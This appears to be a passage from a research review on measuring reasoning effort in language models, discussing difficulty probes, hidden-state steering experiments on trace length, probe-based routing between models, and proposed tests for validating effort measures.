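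A model can represent a problem's difficulty without using it to set the length of the trace. Gjølbye and colleagues tested this in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They found the direction in the hidden state that best predicted difficulty, then pushed the state along it at every step of the trace, toward values for much easier or much harder problems. Average length changed by no more than about 5%, and pushing in a random direction had much the same effect.

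This suggests that the readable signal doesn't control length, but a token limit may have hidden an effect. The traces averaged about 40,000 tokens, more than the 32,768-token limit in the main experiments. If this test had a higher limit and many traces reached it, their length had little room to change. The signal may also affect other things, since Lugoloobi and Russell report that pushing models towards "easier" improved accuracy and reduced hallucination.

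It is unsurprising for a model to carry information that it doesn't act on. To predict text about mathematics, a model probably needs some sense of whether a problem comes from a primary school worksheet or an olympiad, and its hidden state would reflect this even if training never linked it to length. Carlon and colleagues' experiment with announced token budgets was a similar case.

Software outside the model can use the information instead. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to predict which of five combinations of model and effort setting would solve each problem, then sent the problem to one that balanced expected success against cost. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort at about 70% lower cost.

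### What would validate a measure of effort

To test a measure of effort, researchers could use a task with a known number of steps, such as pointer chasing, and check that the measure rises with the number of steps. This would be a better test than accuracy, which can't validate the measure because a model can do a lot of useful work and still fail, or recall an answer with almost no work.

Researchers would also need to interfere with the computation that the measure identifies. For the deep-thinking ratio, they could skip the last few layers only at late-settling tokens, and then only at an equal number of other tokens. If late settling reflects useful work, skipping layers at the late-settling tokens should damage the final answer more. The measure should also distinguish between attempts at the same problem better than length alone does.

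None of these measures has passed all the tests. The deep-thinking ratio has some support from repeated attempts at the same problem, but Chen and colleagues didn't vary the number of steps or remove any computation. Gjølbye and colleagues adjusted for length and also intervened on the hidden state, but pushing it along the difficulty direction had no consistent effect on how directness varied with difficulty. The entropy pattern and the difficulty probes haven't been put through either test as measures of effort.

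On tasks with a known number of steps, trace length itself has the better record, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with repeated operations.
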